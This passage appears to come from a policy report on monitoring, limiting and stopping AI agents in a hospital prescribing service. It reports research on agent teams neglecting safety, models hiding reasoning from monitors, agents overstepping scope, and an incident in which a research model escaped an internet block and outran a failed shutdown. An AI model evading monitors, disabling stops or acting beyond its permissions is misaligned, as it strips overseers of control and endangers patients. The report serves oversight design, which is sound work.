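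Another remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's, though the best trial so far gives little support for making this a general rule. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who recorded their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

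The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order helps people catch mistakes. It did show a problem with asking the doctor first, because the AI was more likely to repeat diagnoses it had seen. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, the risk that Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe. The agent should therefore finish its proposal without seeing the reviewer's judgment.

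Recording a judgment first does not fully protect people from bad advice either. All the physicians in the citation study did this, and many still gave up correct answers. But it does leave a record of when the AI changed someone's mind. The medication service could use this method for one renewal in 20, which would limit the extra work and give reviewers practice in deciding unaided.

### Second readers

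If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they would miss only 9%. About two of the 20 wrong proposals would get through, instead of six with one reviewer. If the second reviewer always follows the first's decision, six still get through, and the hospital pays for two reviews.

It is hard to keep a second reader's judgment independent. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reader should therefore not see the first reader's decision. A double check can also become a formality. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid medicines to patients, participants completed a median of only one of the double check's seven steps. Given the cost, a hospital should probably reserve second readers for the actions that could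 do the most harm and define what they must check.

Other AI models can help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who could see ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green-to-red traffic light, averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who didn't see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

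This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested against planted errors in a randomised trial, and it takes very little of a reviewer's time. We can't tell from the trial whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. Half of the cases contained errors, so the benefit could be smaller where errors are rare. A green light on a wrong proposal could also make a reviewer less careful, and this is more likely to happen if all the models rely on the same outdated medication list.

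### Planting known errors

Seeded errors are known mistakes that a hospital inserts into the review queue to measure how many its reviewers catch. The Spanish guideline's "forced error" mode is a version of this idea. In the medication service it could work as follows:

1. A clinician outside the review team writes faulty proposals based on real mistakes, including omissions such as an allergy missing from the summary.
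2. The software attaches them to fictitious patients with realistic records and mixes them into the queue. Reviewers know that the hospital does this, but not when.
3. A technical block stops every planted proposal from reaching a pharmacy, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. The software tells the reviewer about the planted error straight after the decision, and logs it separately from patient care.

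If a reviewer catches all 29 planted errors, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the reviewer's true catch rate is above 90%. At a true rate of 90%, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, and at any lower rate it would be smaller. Catching 28 of 28 is not quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. If the reviewer misses one error, the hospital needs 45 catches out of 46 to support the same claim.

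The hospital has to fix the number of planted errors in advance, because the calculation is not valid if testing continues until someone catches 29 in a row. The result also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants noticed some hazards much more often than others, and only 55% identified a documented allergy. A test made up mostly of wrong doses could miss a reviewer's difficulty spotting allergies.

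If a reviewer sees one planted error a day among 100 proposals, completing the test alone takes 29 working days. A team of ten could finish in three days, but the result would measure the team's combined performance and could hide a member who catches very few errors. The test is also too harsh to use for discipline, because a reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. A hospital should use it mainly to decide whether the review process works, and give individuals more practice if they repeatedly miss the same kind of error.

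Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, users said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. They reported checking more of it if they had seen more errors, and less if they trusted the tools more. A survey can't establish that seeing errors causes people to check more, but a hospital could test this by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch before and after it starts planting them.

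### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Human review can make results worse if the reviewer changes correct proposals. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians did not diagnose written cases significantly better with GPT-4 (median score 76%) than without it (74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone had the highest average score, 87%, but this was not statistically significantly higher than the score of doctors who used it. Based on the counts Chanda and colleagues report, their AI was right in about 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had seen its answers. AI models have improved since GPT-4, so the gap may now be wider.

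Let *f* be the share of correct proposals that a reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e × c > (1 − e) × f*

If 2% of the agents' proposals are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of those, the reviewer removes 14 errors per 1,000 proposals. A reviewer who wrongly changed more than 1.4% of the 980 correct proposals would add more errors than they removed. If the agents improved until only 0.2% of their proposals were wrong, that limit would fall to 0.14%, or about one correct proposal in 700, so a reviewer who used to reduce errors could begin to increase them.

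The trials don't show that this has already happened in prescribing. They tested doctors who wrote their own diagnoses with AI advice, whereas a reviewer in the medication service decides whether a proposal is safe. Written cases also give the AI and the doctor the same facts, but in a clinic the agents may have an old medication list, and a doctor who calls the patient can learn something missing from the record. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so review can be very effective when the software makes many mistakes that people can recognise.

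The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Wrongly delaying a routine renewal by a day usually matters less than approving one that could stop the patient's heart. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary delays to prevent one such approval, but it should specify how many.

Gaube and colleagues use the term "synergy" for the most demanding kind of oversight, in which people intervene on wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone. To check for this, a hospital has to measure both how often its reviewers approve wrong proposals and how often they change or refuse correct ones. It can plant faulty proposals and correct but unusual ones, and ask independent clinicians to judge a sample of refusals without knowing who proposed what. If reviewers often change correct proposals, the hospital could require them to name the fact that justifies each change, such as a high potassium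 result. If review still causes more harm than it prevents, keeping it only because a person is involved would be bad for patients, and the hospital should consider reviewing that action after it is taken instead.

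## Monitoring each agent and the system they form

A reviewer who approves a prescription renewal sees the agents' combined result and may be unable to tell that one agent gave another incorrect information. Hospitals therefore need to monitor what the agents do as well as review what they propose. Testing each agent separately is not enough, because individually reliable agents can form an unreliable service, and some failures happen in the exchanges between them.

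### How small errors add up

Suppose each of the five agents in the hypothetical medication service handles 99% of cases correctly, and an error by any of them spoils the renewal. If the agents err independently, the chance that all five are right is

*0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951*

About 49 of every 1,000 renewals would then contain an error, although each agent makes an error in only ten. A hospital that required 98% accuracy from each agent would pass all five, even though their combined error rate would be nearly 5%.

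The agents' errors may overlap. If all five agents failed on the same ten cases in every 1,000, 99% of renewals would be right. But agents that fail on the same cases are poor at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose the hospital adds a checking agent that normally catches 80% of errors, so about ten of the 49 get through. If the checking agent uses the same model as the others, it may misread some records in the same way. If half of the 49 errors were shared in this way and the checking agent caught only 20% of those, about 25 would get through.

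### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents. The researchers asked a single agent, and then a team of nine agents using the same model, to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts, one for each coding agent.

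The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, or at least $1,080 per patient across the whole group.

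Teams gave up more sepsis detection than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on this task but the smallest, 3 points, on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or of the same team on different work.

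Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the score gap was weaker in the news task.

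In the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to focus on safety. Neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with the power to change any part. Together, these measures raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, and the specification alone by 15.

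These agents wrote software rather than caring for patients, and all the models came from Anthropic. The setting is still relevant because a medication service also has to balance safety against cost and speed. The records agent could return exactly the list requested, and the medication agent could apply the rules to it correctly, without either agent checking the list against what the patient said. The hospital could have one agent check each complete renewal before the reviewer sees it. That agent should be able to hold a case but not rewrite the other agents' work, because rewriting could introduce errors that nobody else checks.

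### When messages go unread and calls go unanswered

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person. This could happen in healthcare if patients used their own AI assistants to book appointments. In one of the paper's four simulated settings, urgent patients contact a clinic that is already full. To fit one in, an agent has to take a routine patient's slot, then rebook and notify that patient.

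The researchers compared a single coordinator that handled every caller with teams of 17 to 52 agents that could message each other, with one agent per caller. A case succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. The table shows the success rates when patients gave the relevant facts over several calls.

| Model | Single coordinator | Team of agents |
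|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When patients gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank to four points or less for three of the five models.

Missing information explains only part of the problem. In 57% of the cases that the Opus 5 team missed, the agent handling the patient had all the facts about urgency when it last acted. It often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. An urgent patient could therefore wait too long even when the log shows that every message arrived and no agent broke a rule. The clinic would notice the delay only if it measured whether urgent patients got appointments in time.

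When GPT-5.6-terra's agents had no messaging channel, many gave several empty replies in a row, and the simulation software then shut them down. Of the 1,045 urgent patients who gave their facts over several calls, at least 63 rang back and got no answer, and none of them had an appointment by the deadline. A monitor that looks only for wrong actions would miss this failure, because the agents took no action.

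In another setting, agents placed group food orders and made group bookings, and one person in each group had a specific request. In at least 94% of runs, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had received it before acting in only 47% to 67% of runs. Failed cases were then rerun with and without a block that stopped an agent from completing an order while it had unread messages. Agents using Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% without it. The medication service could use the same safeguard by preventing the coordinating agent from sending a prescription until it has read every message about that patient.

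Better instructions also helped. In the clinic, the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish booking before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, above the single coordinator's 84.3%, so separate agents don't always do worse. But the instructions addressed failures the researchers had already seen, and a hospital would first have to identify its own agents' failures.

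A hospital should also repeat its tests whenever it adds agents. In a setting where agents shared a computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. All these results come from simulations, and only the clinic simulation concerns healthcare. The medication service's agents also share a goal, so they may have fewer conflicts than agents that serve different people.

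### When each agent follows the rules but a group of patients loses out

An argument from banking raises a different problem. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 automated components that assess loan applicants. The applicants came from two equally creditworthy groups, but one group had "thin files", meaning short credit histories that made its members harder to assess. Each component marked applicants down for uncertainty:

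*score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty*

In a simulation, each of 200 components gave the same decision to applicants with the same score, so they all passed their individual fairness checks. As the simulation ran, a shared signal about losses made the components more cautious, and the gap between two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points while every component continued to pass its check.

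The researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, designed the simulation to make caution increase, so it shows that this kind of discrimination is possible but not how common it is. They also tested a monitor that compared approval rates across the whole system and reduced the authority of the most cautious components when the gap in rates grew too large. The monitor kept the gap close to 5 points, but it had perfect and immediate information about the gap, which a real monitor would not have.

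Some patients have sparse records, for example because they recently moved to the country or use several clinics. Suppose three agents in the medication service can each send a renewal to a slower manual queue when information is missing. Each agent passes 95% of patients with full records and 85% of patients with sparse records. If the agents decide independently, 85.7% of patients with full records (0.95³) and 61.4% of those with sparse records (0.85³) avoid the queue. A hospital that checked each agent separately and tolerated a ten-point difference would approve all three and miss the 24-point difference across the service.

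Permissions can combine in the same way. The records agent may be allowed to read a patient's HIV result, and the scheduling agent may be allowed to message a transport company. If the first agent passes the result to the second, the service could disclose it to the company even though neither agent exceeded its own permissions.

### What the audit log should contain

To investigate these failures, a hospital needs to be able to reconstruct the whole case. The table lists what the medication service should record.

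| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | The agent's model, instructions, settings and permissions at the time | Medication agent, version 3.2, with the May renewal rules |
| Inputs | The data the agent received, with source and date | A potassium result from 14 months ago |
| Tool calls | The request, the response, any error, and whether the rules allowed it | An allergy search that failed once and then succeeded |
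| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient, content, time sent and time read | The medication list that the records agent sent to the coordinating agent |
| Approvals | Who decided, what was on the screen, what they changed and how long they took | A prescriber who approved the 30-day renewal after two minutes |
| Patient affected | A coded patient identifier and a case number on every entry | Case 4471 |

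Hospitals could easily overlook two of these details. The time an agent read a message matters because, as the group orders showed, an agent can act before it reads what another has sent. Failed tool calls matter because an agent might take a failed allergy search to mean that the patient has no allergies.

Agents from different vendors often produce logs in different formats, so it is hard to follow a case from one agent to the next. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, can help by organising each job as a "trace" made up of "spans". Each span describes one piece of work, how long it took and which earlier step started it. For a renewal, the trace would begin with the patient's request and branch into the record searches, the drafts, the approval and the message to the pharmacy. If every vendor supports the format, the hospital can put all five agents' work in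 a single trace and keep its old logs when it changes suppliers.

Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe their own company's product for detecting tampering with such traces. It calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the recorded data. If someone later changes an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches, but this check can't reveal events that the agent failed to record. The product also links its records to articles of the EU's AI Act, including Article 12 on logging and Article 14 on human oversight. This could save a hospital work in preparing evidence, but it doesn't establish that the hospital complies with the Act.

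### The agent register and the named owner

A log records what agents did, while a register lists which agents exist and who is responsible for them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend recording each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, underlying model and place of use. They also recommend listing what each agent is allowed to do and mapping which agents exchange messages or depend on the same models, data and tools. In the medication service, the map would show that all five agents depend on one medication list.

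Each entry should also have an expiry date, as Prakash and colleagues propose, so that an agent does not keep its access to patient records after its purpose has ended. Their model for grading hospitals sets these targets at its highest level:

- At least 99% of agents have a named owner.
- The hospital logs at least 95% of tool calls.
- It withdraws a retired agent's access within 48 hours.
- No more than 3% of agents run outside their approved settings.

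These numbers come mostly from expert judgment and assumptions. A service with five agents would find it hard to justify leaving any of them without a named owner. Prakash and colleagues also assume a 5% chance per agent each month that its owner departs or changes jobs. If that is roughly right, a hospital with 22 agents would have to replace about one owner a month, so it should connect the register to the staff directory and set up an alert for when an owner leaves.

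As well as an owner for each agent, the hospital should name one senior clinician as owner of the whole service, with the authority to pause it. Otherwise, if the IT department owns the records agent and the pharmacy owns the medication agent, nobody might be responsible for a failure in how the two agents interact.

### What to measure

The hospital should track the following for each agent and, where possible, for the service as a whole:

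- Error rate: the share of cases that clinicians judge wrong when they read a random sample.
- Escalation rate: the share of cases that agents hand to a person.
- Override rate: the share of proposals that reviewers change or refuse.
- Drift: changes in errors or in the mix of decisions over time.
- Differences between patient groups: gaps in errors, delays and refusals by age, sex, language and completeness of records, for example.
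- Unusual volume: sudden changes in the number of renewals, tool calls or records opened.

A change in one of these figures can have several explanations. If the escalation rate falls from 8% to 3%, the agents may have improved, or they may have stopped recognising warning signs. A low override rate is also ambiguous, so the hospital should read it alongside the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A drop in volume to zero should cause as much concern as a surge, since patients may be calling an agent that no longer answers.

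Drift can appear in the mix of decisions before anyone notices an error. Suppose the medication agent normally proposes 90 days' supply in 70% of cases, 30 days in 20%, escalation in 8% and refusal in 2%. After an update, it proposes 90 days in only 50% of cases and 30 days in 40%. Every renewal may still follow the rules, but something has changed. For example, the records agent may no longer be finding recent blood tests.

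De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues turn this comparison into a single score:

*M₂ = 1 − D / log 2*

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 1 if the observed mix matches the expected one exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the example, the score falls only to about 0.96, so the hospital needs past data to learn how much it normally varies. In a simulation, an alarm based on this score came a median of 65 time steps before prohibited actions passed their limit, compared with 12 steps for an alarm that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers designed the simulation so that the harmless categories changed first, which favoured their score. The score can also miss errors that leave the mix unchanged, such as giving the right number of renewals to the wrong patients.

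### A worked drift alarm

Suppose the medication service makes 1,000 proposals each working day and 2% are normally wrong. A clinician reads a random sample of 100 and counts the errors. The hospital has to decide how many errors should set off an alarm. A lower threshold lets it detect real problems sooner, but it will also more often investigate counts that are high only by chance.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each error count. For example, if the true error rate is still 2%, the chance of finding six or more errors among 100 proposals is about 1.5%. That means one false alarm every 65 working days on average.

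| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 4% | Average time to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more errors | 20 days | 2.7 days | 1.4 days |
| 6 or more errors | 65 days | 4.7 days | 1.8 days |
| 7 or more errors | 246 days | 9.4 days | 2.5 days |

A small rise in errors can do more damage than a large one because it takes longer to detect. With a threshold of six, a rise to 6% adds 40 wrong proposals a day and goes undetected for 1.8 days on average, adding about 72 in total. A rise to 4% adds about 94, because it continues for 4.7 days on average at 20 a day. To catch small rises sooner, the hospital can also keep a running total, over several days, of errors above the expected number.

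A threshold of six seems reasonable, since investigating one false alarm every three months is a small burden. But the service will have more than one alarm. If the hospital tracked six measures for each of five agents, and each alarm were independent with the same 1.5% false alarm rate, at least one would go off by chance on 37% of days. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. The hospital should reserve immediate alerts for a few measures tied to serious harm and review the others together once a week.

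Small groups of patients need separate monitoring. If 5% of patients need an interpreter, a daily sample of 100 will include about five of them, and the hospital would need about 20 days to collect 100 of their cases. Meanwhile, a sharp rise in errors for these patients might barely affect the overall error rate. Reading extra cases from small groups would shorten the delay, but the hospital would need to correct for the extra cases when it calculates the overall rate.

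These calculations assume that the clinician spots every error in the sample. A clinician who consistently misses 30% of errors would find an error rate of 1.4% when the true rate is 2%, so the hospital should base the threshold on the rate its own clinicians normally find. It should also decide in advance who responds to an alarm and whether they must pause the agents.

### The Australian criteria as a model text

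The Australian Government's technical standard for government agencies has an addendum on AI agents. The addendum applies to government in general, but a hospital or health regulator could adapt it. Under criterion AGT.8.1, agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. The criterion's explanation adds that agencies should monitor the entire system. Under criterion AGT.8.2, agencies "should" set up a control tower, a central service that shows which agents are running, what they cost, what risks they pose and whether they comply with the rules.

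The text's main strength is that it covers both the agents and the system. Its examples of what to monitor include the order in which agents act, messages and conflicts between agents, failed tool calls, outdated or leaked memory, and attempts to act outside permissions. Monitoring several of these would have revealed the problems in the team experiments.

The examples appear under "may include", however, so an agency could arguably comply without monitoring messages between agents. The criteria also set no frequency, threshold or response time. For healthcare, the list should be mandatory for any service that can affect treatment, and it should also include patient outcomes, such as whether urgent cases got appointments in time. The first example suggests dividing monitoring duties to prevent overlap, but the sepsis experiment suggests that gaps are more dangerous. Having two people check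 whether the medication list is current wastes a little time, but a patient could be harmed if each assumes the other is checking.

A control tower brings its own risks. In the simulation by Prakash and colleagues, the work of central control grew faster than the number of agents, and doubling the agents would require about 2.5 times as much work. If the tower failed, the hospital could also be unable to see any of its agents. Each agent should therefore have its own log and limits, so that its safety does not depend on the tower.

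### Should regulators see agents' behaviour live?

Regulators usually examine failures after they happen. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this works poorly for agents. An agent may act differently the next time it meets a similar case, so one failure reveals little about what that agent or similar systems will do. The paper discusses monitoring by the organisation that uses the agents or "even directly by the regulator", combined with limits that block unwanted actions. It covers online platforms, data protection and finance, but does not specifically analyse healthcare.

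The best argument for giving a health regulator such access is that it could see patterns across hospitals. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data and models may behave alike even if they never interact. If 50 hospitals used the same medication agent and each handled 1,000 renewals a day, an update that caused one dangerous renewal in every 100,000 would produce a case at each hospital about every 100 days. A hospital might treat its case as an isolated mistake, but a regulator with data from all 50 would see one about every two days.

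The regulator could do this with daily counts of errors, overrides and stopped actions, sorted by product and version, rather than a live copy of every patient's case. These counts would show most of the pattern and expose much less private information, and the regulator could ask for individual logs when the counts looked wrong. With a full live feed, the regulator might also share the blame for a dangerous renewal that it could have seen but did nothing about.

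Organisations can also have an incentive to monitor less. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that others can use against an organisation, while one that does little monitoring can claim ignorance. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would reduce that advantage. Regulators could also treat a hospital more leniently if it found a problem through its own monitoring and reported it promptly.

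### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to explain a failure contains a great deal about the patient. Copying every input into the log creates a second medical record, which more of the technical staff may be able to open. The hospital could store links to the original records instead, but those records may change, and an investigator would not know what information the agent had used. It is better to link to a fixed version of each record, keep patients' names separate from the log, and require a reason for opening a full case, since staff who watch for unusual volume need only counts.

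Monitoring also takes time and computing power. Reading the daily sample of 100 cases would use up one clinician's capacity for careful review. Testing a team of agents before use can be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that a team based on Claude Opus 5 processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the units of text that AI models handle, when run once through each of 74 scenarios, or about 46 million per scenario. A small clinic could not afford to test every update this way, so developers should do most of this testing and share the results. The clinic would still have to check how the agents work with its own records and staff.

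### Why visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, so reading it can reveal a problem in advance. If the medication agent wrote that it would skip the potassium check to save time, a second model monitoring it could hold the case.

This method is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these changes came faster than the institute expected.

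OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write, though OpenAI calls these measures imperfect. Models that are better at predicting text in their initial training also reason better without writing. Later training through trial and reward, and training on text that other models produced, can increase models' control over what they write.

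Neither study tested medical agents or showed that a prescribing agent would hide anything. But an agent's explanation may look complete and still leave out what determined its decision. Hospitals should keep recording the reasoning where it is available, because it can expose mistakes and UK AISI says that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. But they should not accept it as proof that a check took place. If the medication agent writes that it confirmed the patient's potassium level, the monitor should find the search in the log that returned the result, and confirm that the result belonged to the right patient and was recent enough.

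## Limiting, stopping and reversing what agents do

When monitoring shows that an agent is making dangerous mistakes, staff have to stop it, keep treating patients without it and undo what they can. How far the damage spreads depends largely on the hospital's earlier decisions about what each agent may do, how fast it may work and who can switch it off.

### How many patients a fault can reach

If each action affects a different patient, the number of patients exposed to a fault is

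*patients affected = actions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to stop)*

Suppose an update makes the records agent in the hypothetical medication service return outdated medication lists. The service sends 40 renewals an hour, and the reviewers approve them because they see the same outdated lists. Staff take 6 hours to notice and another 15 minutes to stop the agents, so the fault affects 40 × (6 + 0.25) = 250 patients. Many won't be harmed, because their medicines haven't changed, but staff will have to check all 250.

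| Control | What it changes | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | | 250 |
| Narrow permissions | Which actions can go wrong at all | 0 if they block the action, otherwise 250 |
| A cap of 10 renewals an hour | Actions per hour | 63 |
| An automatic pause that detects the fault after an hour and takes effect at once | Hours to detect and hours to stop | 40 |
| A manual stop that takes 35 seconds | Hours to stop | 240 |
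| Reversal | None of the terms, but it reduces the harm to people already affected | 250 |

Detection takes up 96% of the time in this example, so stopping the agent faster would spare only about ten patients. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* also treats the delay between an action and its discovery as what matters for safety.

### Narrow permissions

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. The records agent needs to read files but not change them, and the scheduling agent doesn't need to see test results. With SMART on FHIR, a hospital can limit an agent to certain types of data, for certain patients, during a certain session. The handbook chapter warns that many commercial tools request broad access at setup because it simplifies integration. It advises hospitals to negotiate for the minimum access the tool needs to work as advertised.

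Written instructions are a poor substitute for technical limits. The chapter describes "scope creep", in which an agent authorised to route messages also drafts a patient message that no clinician requested, because the extra step looks helpful. Reed and colleagues argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that organisations have to restrict its scope by technical means.

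A reviewer's approval to send a prescription should cover one patient, one medicine and one dose, and it should expire if a new test result arrives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, describes a service that checks authority at the last moment and rejects outdated proposals. It also discusses "authority resurrection", a risk when staff restore an agent from a saved copy. The restored agent could hold an approval it had already used, so the prescribing system should keep its own record of used approvals.

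### Caps on volume and dose

A volume cap limits how many actions an agent can take in an hour or a day. If the medication service normally sends 40 renewals an hour, a cap of 60 would stop a runaway loop but do nothing about a fault that spreads at normal speed. Lowering the cap to 10 would reduce exposure to that fault too, but staff would have to handle the other 30 requests each hour themselves.

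Dose caps make each mistake less dangerous, though they don't reduce the number of patients affected. The prescribing system could reject any renewal that differs from the dose a clinician last prescribed or exceeds 90 days' supply. The supply limit has to count the patient's earlier renewals, or two 90-day renewals sent a minute apart would both pass.

A hospital can also make the agents wait for a check after a fixed number of actions. Suppose they stop after every 80 renewals until a clinician has read a random ten. If a fault has caused errors in 16 of the 80, the clinician has a 91% chance of seeing at least one bad renewal. If it has caused errors in only two, the chance is 24%. This kind of cap therefore works well only against common faults.

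### Automatic pauses

The handbook chapter recommends that clinical agents disengage when they leave the conditions they were designed for, as an aircraft's autopilot does. An agent that sorts messages might pause if it sent an unusual share of them to one destination. An agent that requests approval from insurers might pause if one insurer's approval rate moved far from its usual level. The chapter also recommends that clinicians and the hospital's informatics staff set these conditions together rather than leave them to the vendor.

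It also suggests that an agent could pause when it meets a clinical situation that its training didn't cover. That would be hard to implement, because software often fails to detect unfamiliar cases. A fixed condition is more dependable. For example, the medication service could pause if more than 5% of allergy searches in an hour failed, or if even one prescription went out without a matching approval.

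Automatic pauses help most at night, when an alarm might otherwise wait for someone to read it.

### Stopping one agent or the whole service

Stopping only one agent limits the disruption if the others can work without it. The medication service can run without its scheduling agent if clerks book the blood tests, but it can't run safely without its records agent, because the medication agent might treat missing data as a record with no problems. The software should therefore hold any case that depends on a stopped agent.

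Staff should stop the whole service if they don't know which agent is at fault or if false information may already have passed between agents. The stop also has to cover queued messages, since a prescription scheduled for 6 pm could otherwise go out after staff shut the service down at 5 pm.

The chapter recommends a stop mechanism for every agent that submits insurance requests, places orders or changes a medication list, but does not require one for agents that only read records. That exemption is a mistake. If one of these agents started opening thousands of files it had no reason to read, the hospital would need to stop it quickly, because nobody can undo a breach of privacy.

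Supervising nurses should have the same authority as reviewers to stop the service, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a delayed one. The service should restart only after the senior clinician who owns it confirms that someone has found and fixed the cause.

### Why the stop must lie outside the agents' permissions

Stopping an agent by sending it an instruction relies on the malfunctioning agent to carry it out. An agent caught in a loop might never read the instruction. An agent that can change its own settings might disable the stop while trying to finish a task, and Reed and colleagues warn that training through trial and reward may encourage agents to get around monitoring and limits. In the medication service, the hospital could let staff block the agents' login accounts and the connection to pharmacies. Once staff block both, the agents can't send prescriptions.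 No agent should have permission to unblock either.

AI companies face the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement on how it contains its own models. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) that the computers running the models enforce the stop, so it does not depend on each research project building its own.

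A hospital could ask a vendor for a similar time limit, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to intervene. In an incident two months earlier, a research model got around a block on internet access, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). At 40 renewals an hour, the same delays would affect about 110 patients. If a working 35-second stop had followed the alert immediately, the number would have been about ten.

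OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system stops model output if Control Room goes down. A hospital should copy this rule for sending prescriptions, but the rule would be dangerous for an agent that warns nurses about falling oxygen levels, because a failure in the control system would also stop the warnings. The hospital should decide separately for each action what happens when the control system fails.

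### When stopping the agents harms patients

Halting a hospital's agents may leave patients without treatment, whereas a company that halts a research model loses time and money. A patient could run out of tablets, and suddenly stopping some medicines, such as those for epilepsy, can be dangerous. If a monitoring agent stops, nurses may take the silence to mean that every patient is well. Handovers can also fail, for example if a conversation closes just after a patient tells the intake agent that his face is swelling.

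If 40 requests an hour keep arriving and one prescriber can handle only 12, at five minutes each, 224 requests will be waiting after an eight-hour pause. The hospital would need four prescribers to keep up. But if only one patient in ten is about to run out of tablets, a single prescriber can handle those four requests an hour and leave the rest until the next day. Someone therefore has to sort the requests by how much medicine each patient has left.

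EU law makes this planning more urgent. Reed and colleagues read the AI Act as imposing an absolute duty to suspend a system that may present a risk, whereas most of a deploying organisation's duties under the Act require care. A hospital with no other way to renew prescriptions might have to choose between breaking the law and leaving patients without medicine.

### The fallback plan

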